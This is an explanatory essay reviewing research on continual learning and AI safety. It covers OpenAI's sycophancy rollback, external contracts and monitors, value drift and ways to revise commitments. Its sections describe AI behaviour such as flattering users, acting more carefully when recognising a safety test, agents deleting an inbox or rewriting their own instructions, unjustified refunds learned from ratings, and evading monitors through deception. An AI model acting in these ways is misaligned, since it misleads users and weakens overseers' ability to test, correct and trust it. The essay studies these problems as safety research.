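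A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, and every other signal does the reverse. The primary signal has a weight of 7 and the others have a combined weight of 3, so the honest answer leads by 4 points. Adding either of two new signals, each with a weight of 3, cuts the lead to 1. If the developer adds both, the flattering answer leads by 2, even though each change passes a test on its own.

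The primary signal was in effect a soft constraint on flattery, and OpenAI could weaken it without deciding to reduce its weight. A primal-dual method, which raises the penalty for a violation until the constraint holds, might have corrected for the new signals. But it would have needed a measure of sycophancy, which OpenAI's release tests did not include.

The tests OpenAI did have generally gave good results. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this test was unlikely to reveal that training had relied too much on those ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

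By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours and was possible because OpenAI still had that complete version. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let behavioural problems block a release even if the A/B test results were good.

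The episode shows that an update trained partly on users' reactions can weaken a commitment in a very widely used product. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and neither of its two accounts compares the update with a version trained without the new signal. The accounts also do not give the share of sycophantic answers before and after the update, so the size of the change is unknown.

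### Learning in a factory

Continual learning would be useful to manufacturers, who often can't keep old data for retraining. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested a method called ReCL on data from the engineering company Bosch. One dataset came from a high-volume precision-machining process and was used to predict when machines would need maintenance. Another was a stream of live machine data.

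ReCL replays old data without storing any. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, an earlier version of the work, explain how. After enough training, the weights w of certain networks are close to a weighted sum of the output gradients for the training examples. ReCL starts with random inputs and adjusts them to minimise

‖w − Σ λᵢgᵢ‖²,

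where gᵢ is the gradient for the i-th made-up input and λᵢ is its weight in the sum. The inputs come to resemble the old training data, and the learner mixes them with the new data.

Janetzky and colleagues report large gains on both the Bosch data and standard image tests. But better predictions on factory data don't show how much money or downtime the method would save, or whether it would keep working through years of updates. The method may also be unsuitable where old data was deleted for confidentiality, since it depends on the weights still containing that data.

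*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes another learning system that Bosch has used daily on a production line. It is a chatbot that answers maintenance questions by looking up past faults in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. User feedback helps the plant's staff find and fill gaps in the graph, so the system learns without any change to its language model.

In eight months, the chatbot gave 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. The researchers calculate a confidence interval of 3.41% to 4.13%, but they point out that nobody checked the answers users hadn't flagged. The interval therefore covers only confirmed errors, and the true error rate could be much higher. If users noticed only half of the wrong answers, the true rate would be 7.5%.

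Experts could estimate the true error rate with little work by checking a random sample of the unflagged answers. Suppose they examined 400 of the 10,135 and found 8 wrong. That would suggest about 200 undetected errors in all, and a true error rate of about 5.7%. Measuring how much the feedback had helped would still require running the same questions through the original graph.

### Why safety tests lose force

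Tests before release are useful because the model that people use is the same one that the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this stops being true once a model learns in use. It gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then changes in three ways over six months:

- It learns about attacks on software from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, so the test of its dangerous abilities is out of date.
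- It learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and it refuses less often.
- It learns to recognise the style of a safety test and is more careful there than elsewhere.

These changes are hypothetical, and none requires an attacker. Each resembles something seen in the experiments, such as how agents' refusals weakened as they learned from harmless tasks.

How long a test result stays valid depends on how much each update can change the model and how often updates occur. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in testing, and regulators require at least 97%. Each update lowers the rate by 0.1 points, or one more failure per 1,000 requests, which is far too small a change for most tests to detect. After 20 updates, the model is at the required minimum. At the ten-week pace of GPT-4o's major updates, that would take almost four years. If every update took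 five hours, as Composer's can, it would take just over four days. To catch such a decline, the Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that was tested, and retesting it automatically if it exceeds that limit.

I think the Initiative underestimates the problem of stored memory, which it treats as smaller because anyone who finds a harmful document can delete it. In laboratory experiments, stored experience made agents less safe while their weights stayed the same. OpenAI has also seen cases in which a user's memories made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a general effect. A tester who opens a new account examines the model with an empty memory, and the same weights may behave differently for someone who has used the model for a year.

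The Initiative also recommends monitoring models after release and keeping detailed logs of what they learn. Users often can't tell whether a model has changed since the day before. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that it had given too little detail about the changes in its release notes. A developer that kept the tested version could run both it and the current version on the same random sample of real requests and compare the answers. This would show how often behaviour had changed and whether the updates were responsible. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they have neither the old versions nor the requests.

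## Arguments about which commitments to fix and where to keep them

The experiments give designers good reason not to trust a learning agent to keep its own commitments. The effects of safety training faded when later training rewarded the opposite, and stored notes made agents refuse less even though their weights hadn't changed. Some researchers therefore want to keep commitments in a place the agent can't alter. Critics point out that a commitment nobody can revise might be wrong, conflict with another, or change in meaning as the agent learns.

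### Keeping limits outside the learner

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes two incidents with OpenClaw, a language-model agent that acts on a user's behalf. In both, the commitment was text that the agent could lose or rewrite. One agent had an instruction to ask before acting on the user's email. When its working memory filled up, the system compacted the text and dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. Another agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file defining its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the effect for two weeks.

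In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose putting a robot's commitments in a contract outside the learner. The contract lists the robot's purpose, the acts it must never perform, the permissions it has, the bodies it may use and the people who may change any of this. The robot's weights, memories and skills can change freely, but it can't gain a permission without its operator's cryptographic signature. Before the robot carries out an action, a separate monitoring program checks it by its effects, such as what it reads, changes or spends. The monitor never inspects the weights or relies on the model's assessment of itself, so it works the same way however much the model changes.

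The robot's identity is a hash, a short code computed from the contract's text that changes if anyone alters the text. An inspector can use it to verify that a robot still has the permissions its operator approved, even after years of learning. A hash of the weights would be useless for this, because it would change as soon as the robot learned anything.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a robot stocks shelves in a shop, and its contract limits how hard it may grip. Qin and colleagues give the example of a glass shelf that flexes, which the design would handle as follows:

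1. The robot notices the problem and records that it should use a lower grip on this shelf.
2. Later, the system turns the robot's separate experiences into standing rules. A rule to grip lower on glass shelves only improves something the robot may already do. The system accepts the rule and logs it, and the hash stays the same.
3. The same experiences might instead produce the rule "override grip limits when uncertain". This would give the robot new authority, so the system has to refuse it. If the rule slipped through, the monitor could still block any grip above the limit.
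4. The robot writes a program for stocking glass shelves. The program declares what kinds of effect it needs, and the system compares them with the contract. If they all fit, the robot can use the program without asking anyone.
5. If the program also needs to open a locked cabinet, which the contract doesn't allow, the operator has to sign a change to the contract. This produces a new hash, which goes on a public record.

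Whether the robot can keep learning forever depends on how much it can do with its permitted effects. In the bandit with hidden switches, banning half the switches left endless things to learn, but permitting only a short list of them did not.

### How well the monitor works

Qin and colleagues tested several monitors in software against 32 disguised attacks, such as reaching a protected file through an alias. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75% of the attacks through. Two that looked for forbidden text or file paths let through 50% and 25%. One that tracked what each action actually touched as it ran let none through. However, some of these attacks had already beaten the simpler monitors before this last one was built, so its designers knew what to look for. The sample is also small, so a monitor that misses 9% of attacks in general would still have about a 5% chance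 of stopping all 32.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor detects every relevant effect. Rice's theorem implies that no program can do this for arbitrary code, so Qin and colleagues restrict the agent to a set of well-defined actions. This approach is practical for moving files or limiting force, but not for detecting deception, so an external monitor suits limits on behaviour better than commitments about values.

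Qin and colleagues also tried teaching models the operator's rules. Three small models became more cautious in general instead of learning the specific rule, and scrambling the rules hardly changed the effect. Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made reasonable choices with or without the rule. Qin and colleagues conclude that these models were following their own judgement rather than the operator's, but the test may have been too easy to show what the rule did.

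They know of no experiment that follows one robot through a whole working life both with and without such a contract, so it is unknown how much ability a robot would lose under one.

### Who may change the limits

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) applies a similar principle to personal assistants. An assistant may learn, for example, which messages its user wants to hear about immediately, but its learning process can't revise its hard constraints, which change only with explicit approval. Permissions can shrink but never grow as one agent passes work to another. If an assistant may spend £500 on a trip and authorizes a booking agent to spend £200, the booking agent can't spend more than £200. Hard limits from several parties all apply at once, so adding a party can only reduce the options, possibly to none.

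Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical. It also points out that before any learning, the agent has to translate its user's wishes into constraints. "Take care of my travel" might become a spending cap and a ban on unconfirmed bookings. If the translation is wrong, protecting the constraints from change preserves the mistake.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can be so tight that the robot is of little use, or so loose that it makes no difference. The operator can correct the contract, but this takes attention. Suppose one operator supervises 500 robots, and each requests one new permission a day. In an eight-hour day, the operator has less than a minute per request and will probably start approving requests without reading them. Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter form of approval for routine requests that fall within limits agreed in advance. If 90% of requests are routine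 and take almost no time, the operator has nearly ten minutes for each of the other 50.

### Does a continual learner need a protected core?

Osmani (2026), in *General Machine Learning Theory for Learning Under Variable Regimes*, gives a more abstract argument for keeping some commitments fixed. Osmani considers learners whose data, memory and standards of judgement can all change, and counts them as learning only if their performance improves and each change preserves a "protected core", the part of the standard that defines the learning problem. The core could be a maximum level of risk, a safety condition or a ranking of outcomes.

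On this account, every such learner has a protected core only by definition, because Osmani doesn't count a change that destroys the core as a legitimate continuation of learning. This doesn't show that an agent without a core would fail to acquire skills.

A better argument for the definition is that improvement has to be judged against a constant standard. If a company judges an agent on speed one year and on accuracy the next, it can't say that the agent has improved without some standard that applies to both years. But that standard could be minimal, such as the number of customers who got what they needed, and it need not include honesty or any other core commitment. An agent's values could also change in overlapping steps, from A and B to B and C, and then to C and D. Each step keeps half of the values, but none of the original ones remain at the end. Osmani's definition excludes this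 sequence if the core is A and B, but a designer still has to prevent it.

Osmani also argues that some cores should be hard constraints, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a fixed penalty. Osmani concedes that ordinary constrained learning can handle a constraint that never changes, and says the new theory is needed only when commitments build up in memory as the learner's situation changes.

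One of Osmani's theorems shows how an agent could keep changing indefinitely without straying far from its core. Let W measure how far it has strayed. If each update removes a fraction α of W on average and adds at most d, the expected value of W settles at or below d/α. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.03, that limit is 0.3. If the updates removed nothing, the same additions could raise W by as much as 30 over 1,000 updates. The theorem assumes this correction, but for a real agent someone has to supply it. Regular character training is one candidate, though it was too weak in Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, where the other rewards worked against it.

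It may also be impossible to check exactly whether an update preserves the core. Osmani expects practical systems, especially deep networks, to rely on approximate or statistical checks, so even a protected core could still be lost.

### Control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) see a basic tension between controlling an open-ended search and letting it be creative. The designer can't specify the result in advance, so the search has to reward something indirect. They distinguish what the designer wants from what the search rewards and from what the resulting agents pursue.

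Their main example is evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control and care about justice, art and love. If people organised society solely to maximise reproduction, they would lose most of what they value. An agent under strict control might similarly be unable to outgrow a bad objective.

But a designer who wanted only reproduction would see birth control as a failure of control. People approve of how evolution turned out because they judge it by human values, but they might not approve of whatever an AI came to value after outgrowing the values they gave it.

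Ecoffet and colleagues also compare two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including how to make better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may share, and progress suffers. The comparison leaves out the options in between, such as letting scientists choose their own topics but banning work on nerve gas.

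Sheth and colleagues argue that constraints on an open-ended system need continual updating. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which the system keeps producing surprising outputs, so a safety assessment of its present outputs may be a poor guide to later ones. However, an unpredictable output can still have predictable properties. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts but were always legal, and a program can check the legality of any Go move, however original. A new invention, by contrast, may cause a kind of harm that no existing test covers.

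### When no action satisfies every rule

Fixed constraints can also conflict in situations nobody foresaw. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) simulated such conflicts for an uncrewed naval ship.

In one scenario, a ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it receives a report that a sailor fell overboard between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back 10 miles and still reach port. Under a strategy that weighed the value of a rescue against that of returning, the ship sometimes found the sailor and then left. Most people would consider this unacceptable, because they treat rescue as a duty once they have found someone. Under another strategy, the ship gave up the search when fuel ran low but never abandoned a sailor it had spotted. This strategy performed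 almost as well on both goals.

In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the naval ship can protect only one. Ranking the agent's rules doesn't help, because the conflict is between four cases of the same duty. Over 1,000 simulations, the best of three strategies combined each ship's likely ransom with the chance of arriving in time. This strategy worked only if the agent's information was up to date. When the agent ignored a memo about new water cannons, it sometimes protected ships that could have defended themselves.

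Jones and colleagues conclude that agents must be able to reinterpret constraints, for example by treating a duty as one consideration to weigh against others. They didn't study what people would decide, and they built the conflicts into the scenarios. The results show that a fixed list of rules can't settle every case, but not that an agent should be free to rewrite the list. In the pirate scenario, the agent decides how best to carry out a duty that stays the same.

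Prohibitions are easier to hold fixed than duties. An agent that can safely stop can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, which is why Ferreira's design always keeps waiting and inaction available. Duties to act can conflict with each other and with prohibitions. Inaction is also harmful if a sailor is in the water, and a monitor that can only block actions can't make the ship go back.

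### When the words stay the same and the meaning changes

In the forum post *The alignment stability problem*, Seth Herd argues that continued learning can change what a goal means to an agent, even if the agent never decides to change the goal.

Suppose an agent has a fixed rule against sharing personal data without permission. At first, it counts location records as personal data. After months of working with datasets that describe records without names as "anonymous", it begins to share location records with the names removed. A few locations are often enough to identify someone, so the agent is now breaking the rule as its designer meant it, even though the rule's text and hash haven't changed.

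An external monitor also needs a definition of personal data, which will go out of date if it is fixed and could drift if the monitor learns. People could approve changes to it, as they do with changes to the contract, but they would first have to notice that it needed changing.

Herd expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to try to stop its own goals from changing. That could help if it had one clear and correct goal, but an agent with several goals might reflect on them and end up with only one. He is somewhat encouraged that most people seem to go on wanting to help others even if they gain or lose a religion. But human lives are short, and this stability may depend on continuing rewards, such as the pleasure of making someone happy. One commenter replied that people wouldn't need locks if they were reliably aligned. Another thought an agent could solve most of the problem by continuing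 to learn what people value, but noted that human values change too.

### How learning on the job may change values

The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which an agent's values might change after release.

During ordinary training, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent that learns on the job is shaped by whatever the job rewards, which the developer doesn't choose. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. It also cites an experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use.

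An agent may come to see several of its values as special cases of a simpler one, a process that the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. For example, someone who cares about honesty, fairness and kindness might become a utilitarian and decide that all three matter only because they increase welfare. This could lead them to care more about animals, or to conclude that killing everyone would be justified because it would end suffering. An agent might start reflecting on its values because its goals conflict or its understanding of the world has changed. If it valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness didn't exist, it would have to work out what to value instead. Until recently, such conclusions disappeared at the end of a chat, but an agent with lasting memory can keep them.

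If agents share a memory, one agent's conclusions can reach all the others. The post draws on Alex Mallen's argument that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on.

These routes could combine. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and store the principle where other agents will read it. The evidence is strongest for the first route, since Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent learned from its ratings to give unjustified refunds. The case for reflection rests mainly on comparisons with human philosophers, and the post acknowledges that other researchers disagree about what would trigger such changes.

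### Updates that people can read and limit

All three routes are more dangerous if updates are unbounded and opaque. An update process is bounded if it can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that the developer tested. It is readable if people can see what the agent has learned. Both are matters of degree. If the agent stores what it learns in readable notes, a developer can look for signs of changing values, filter out dangerous material and delete memories if the agent drifts too far. All of this is much harder when learning makes opaque changes to the weights.

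Readable updates have their own risks. An agent whose personality is stored in text files could start copies of itself without stealing any weights. People who read the updates may also miss a problem, since notes from harmless tasks made agents less safe in experiments.

Bounded updates may also limit what an agent can learn. The post quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models could invent whole new fields by themselves and thinks they would at least have to keep changing their weights to do it. If he is right, the most open-ended learning would need the updates that are hardest to inspect. The post suggests companies might use such agents mainly in-house and regularly release tested snapshots. But competition could push them to release the agents themselves, especially if less restricted open models were much more capable.

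Continual learning may also help alignment. Readable memories give a monitor something to check besides the agent's reasoning and actions. If an agent misbehaves in a new situation, the developer could correct it quickly with further training instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. An honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. But the post acknowledges that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values as well. One commenter suggested that what an agent chooses to remember could be better evidence of its values than what it says.

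### Accepting some misalignment

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that nobody can fully align a robot capable of open-ended learning. People disagree about who should choose its values and which ones to include. Values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to express them completely. The aim should therefore be to make the remaining risk acceptable, as with a playground, where a good designer can't prevent every fall but can make sure that children don't fall far or land on concrete.

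Van Lier and colleagues accept a remaining risk only if there are credible limits on the harm, a public justification that considers who bears the risk, and a way to revise the assessment. Revision may be needed because conditions change. For example, a metal slide that was once safe can burn children in a hotter climate. In their view, a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Their position is therefore compatible with a few strict limits, even though it rejects the goal of perfect alignment.

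They recommend introducing a robot in stages. Developers first test it and check that its appearance doesn't mislead people about its abilities. Experts then decide where it may work. Next, the robot learns in an organisation, such as a museum or hospital, where several people supervise it and rule out unwanted behaviour. This produces an "authorized envelope" of behaviours that the robot may learn in private homes. People can update the envelope later.

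The paper doesn't explain how to enforce the envelope inside a learning system. It also compares robots to animals. People can partly anticipate what an animal will do from its body, past behaviour and surroundings, but a robot may be harder to anticipate because it could acquire a skill overnight that no robot of its type has had before. Van Lier and colleagues leave open how the framework would apply to systems based on language models.

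### A fixed procedure for revising values

A designer could also fix the procedure for changing commitments and leave most of the commitments open. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes a system that does this for rules about an agent's actions. When an action breaks the policy for a task, the system proposes a new rule that specifies when and how to intervene. It rejects exact duplicates and may postpone rules that closely resemble existing ones. Accepted rules go into an external store, and the language model stays the same. The procedure can respond only to labelled violations, so it would miss a harm that the policy didn't cover.

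In *What If AI Alignment Is a Skill, Not a State?*, Parshall proposes a similar division for values. A fixed "anchor" would contain only two commitments: the AI must find its way between competing human values, and it must protect the process for doing so, in which no participant can remove another. Everything else would belong to a "compact" that could keep changing because, Parshall argues, every generation gets something wrong. A superintelligent AI locked into the prevailing values of 1826 would have preserved slavery and the subjugation of women.

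In Parshall's design, people set up software agents to represent their values. Pairs of these agents judge the AI's answers, and a training update goes ahead only if neither agent in the pair is worse off. When the two agents disagree, the AI can see both reactions and try again, which gives it practice at finding acceptable compromises.

This procedure might not have prevented the lock-in of 1826. A slaveholder's agent and an enslaved person's agent would have blocked each other's updates, so the balance would have depended on the other pairs. But enslaved people would probably have had no agents. The anchor also depends on concepts whose meaning can shift, such as who counts as a participant.

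Parshall considers another objection the most serious. An AI that becomes skilled at satisfying pairs of very different judges may also become skilled at deceiving them, by finding answers that please both while serving a hidden aim. His partial reply is that a consistent bias would show up as a pattern across many pairs. Separately trained agents could also monitor the AI, and the people behind those agents could make spot checks. He adds that any method for training capable AI has this problem. But he calls it unresolved, and he has proposed experiments to test whether detection would keep up as the AI became more capable.
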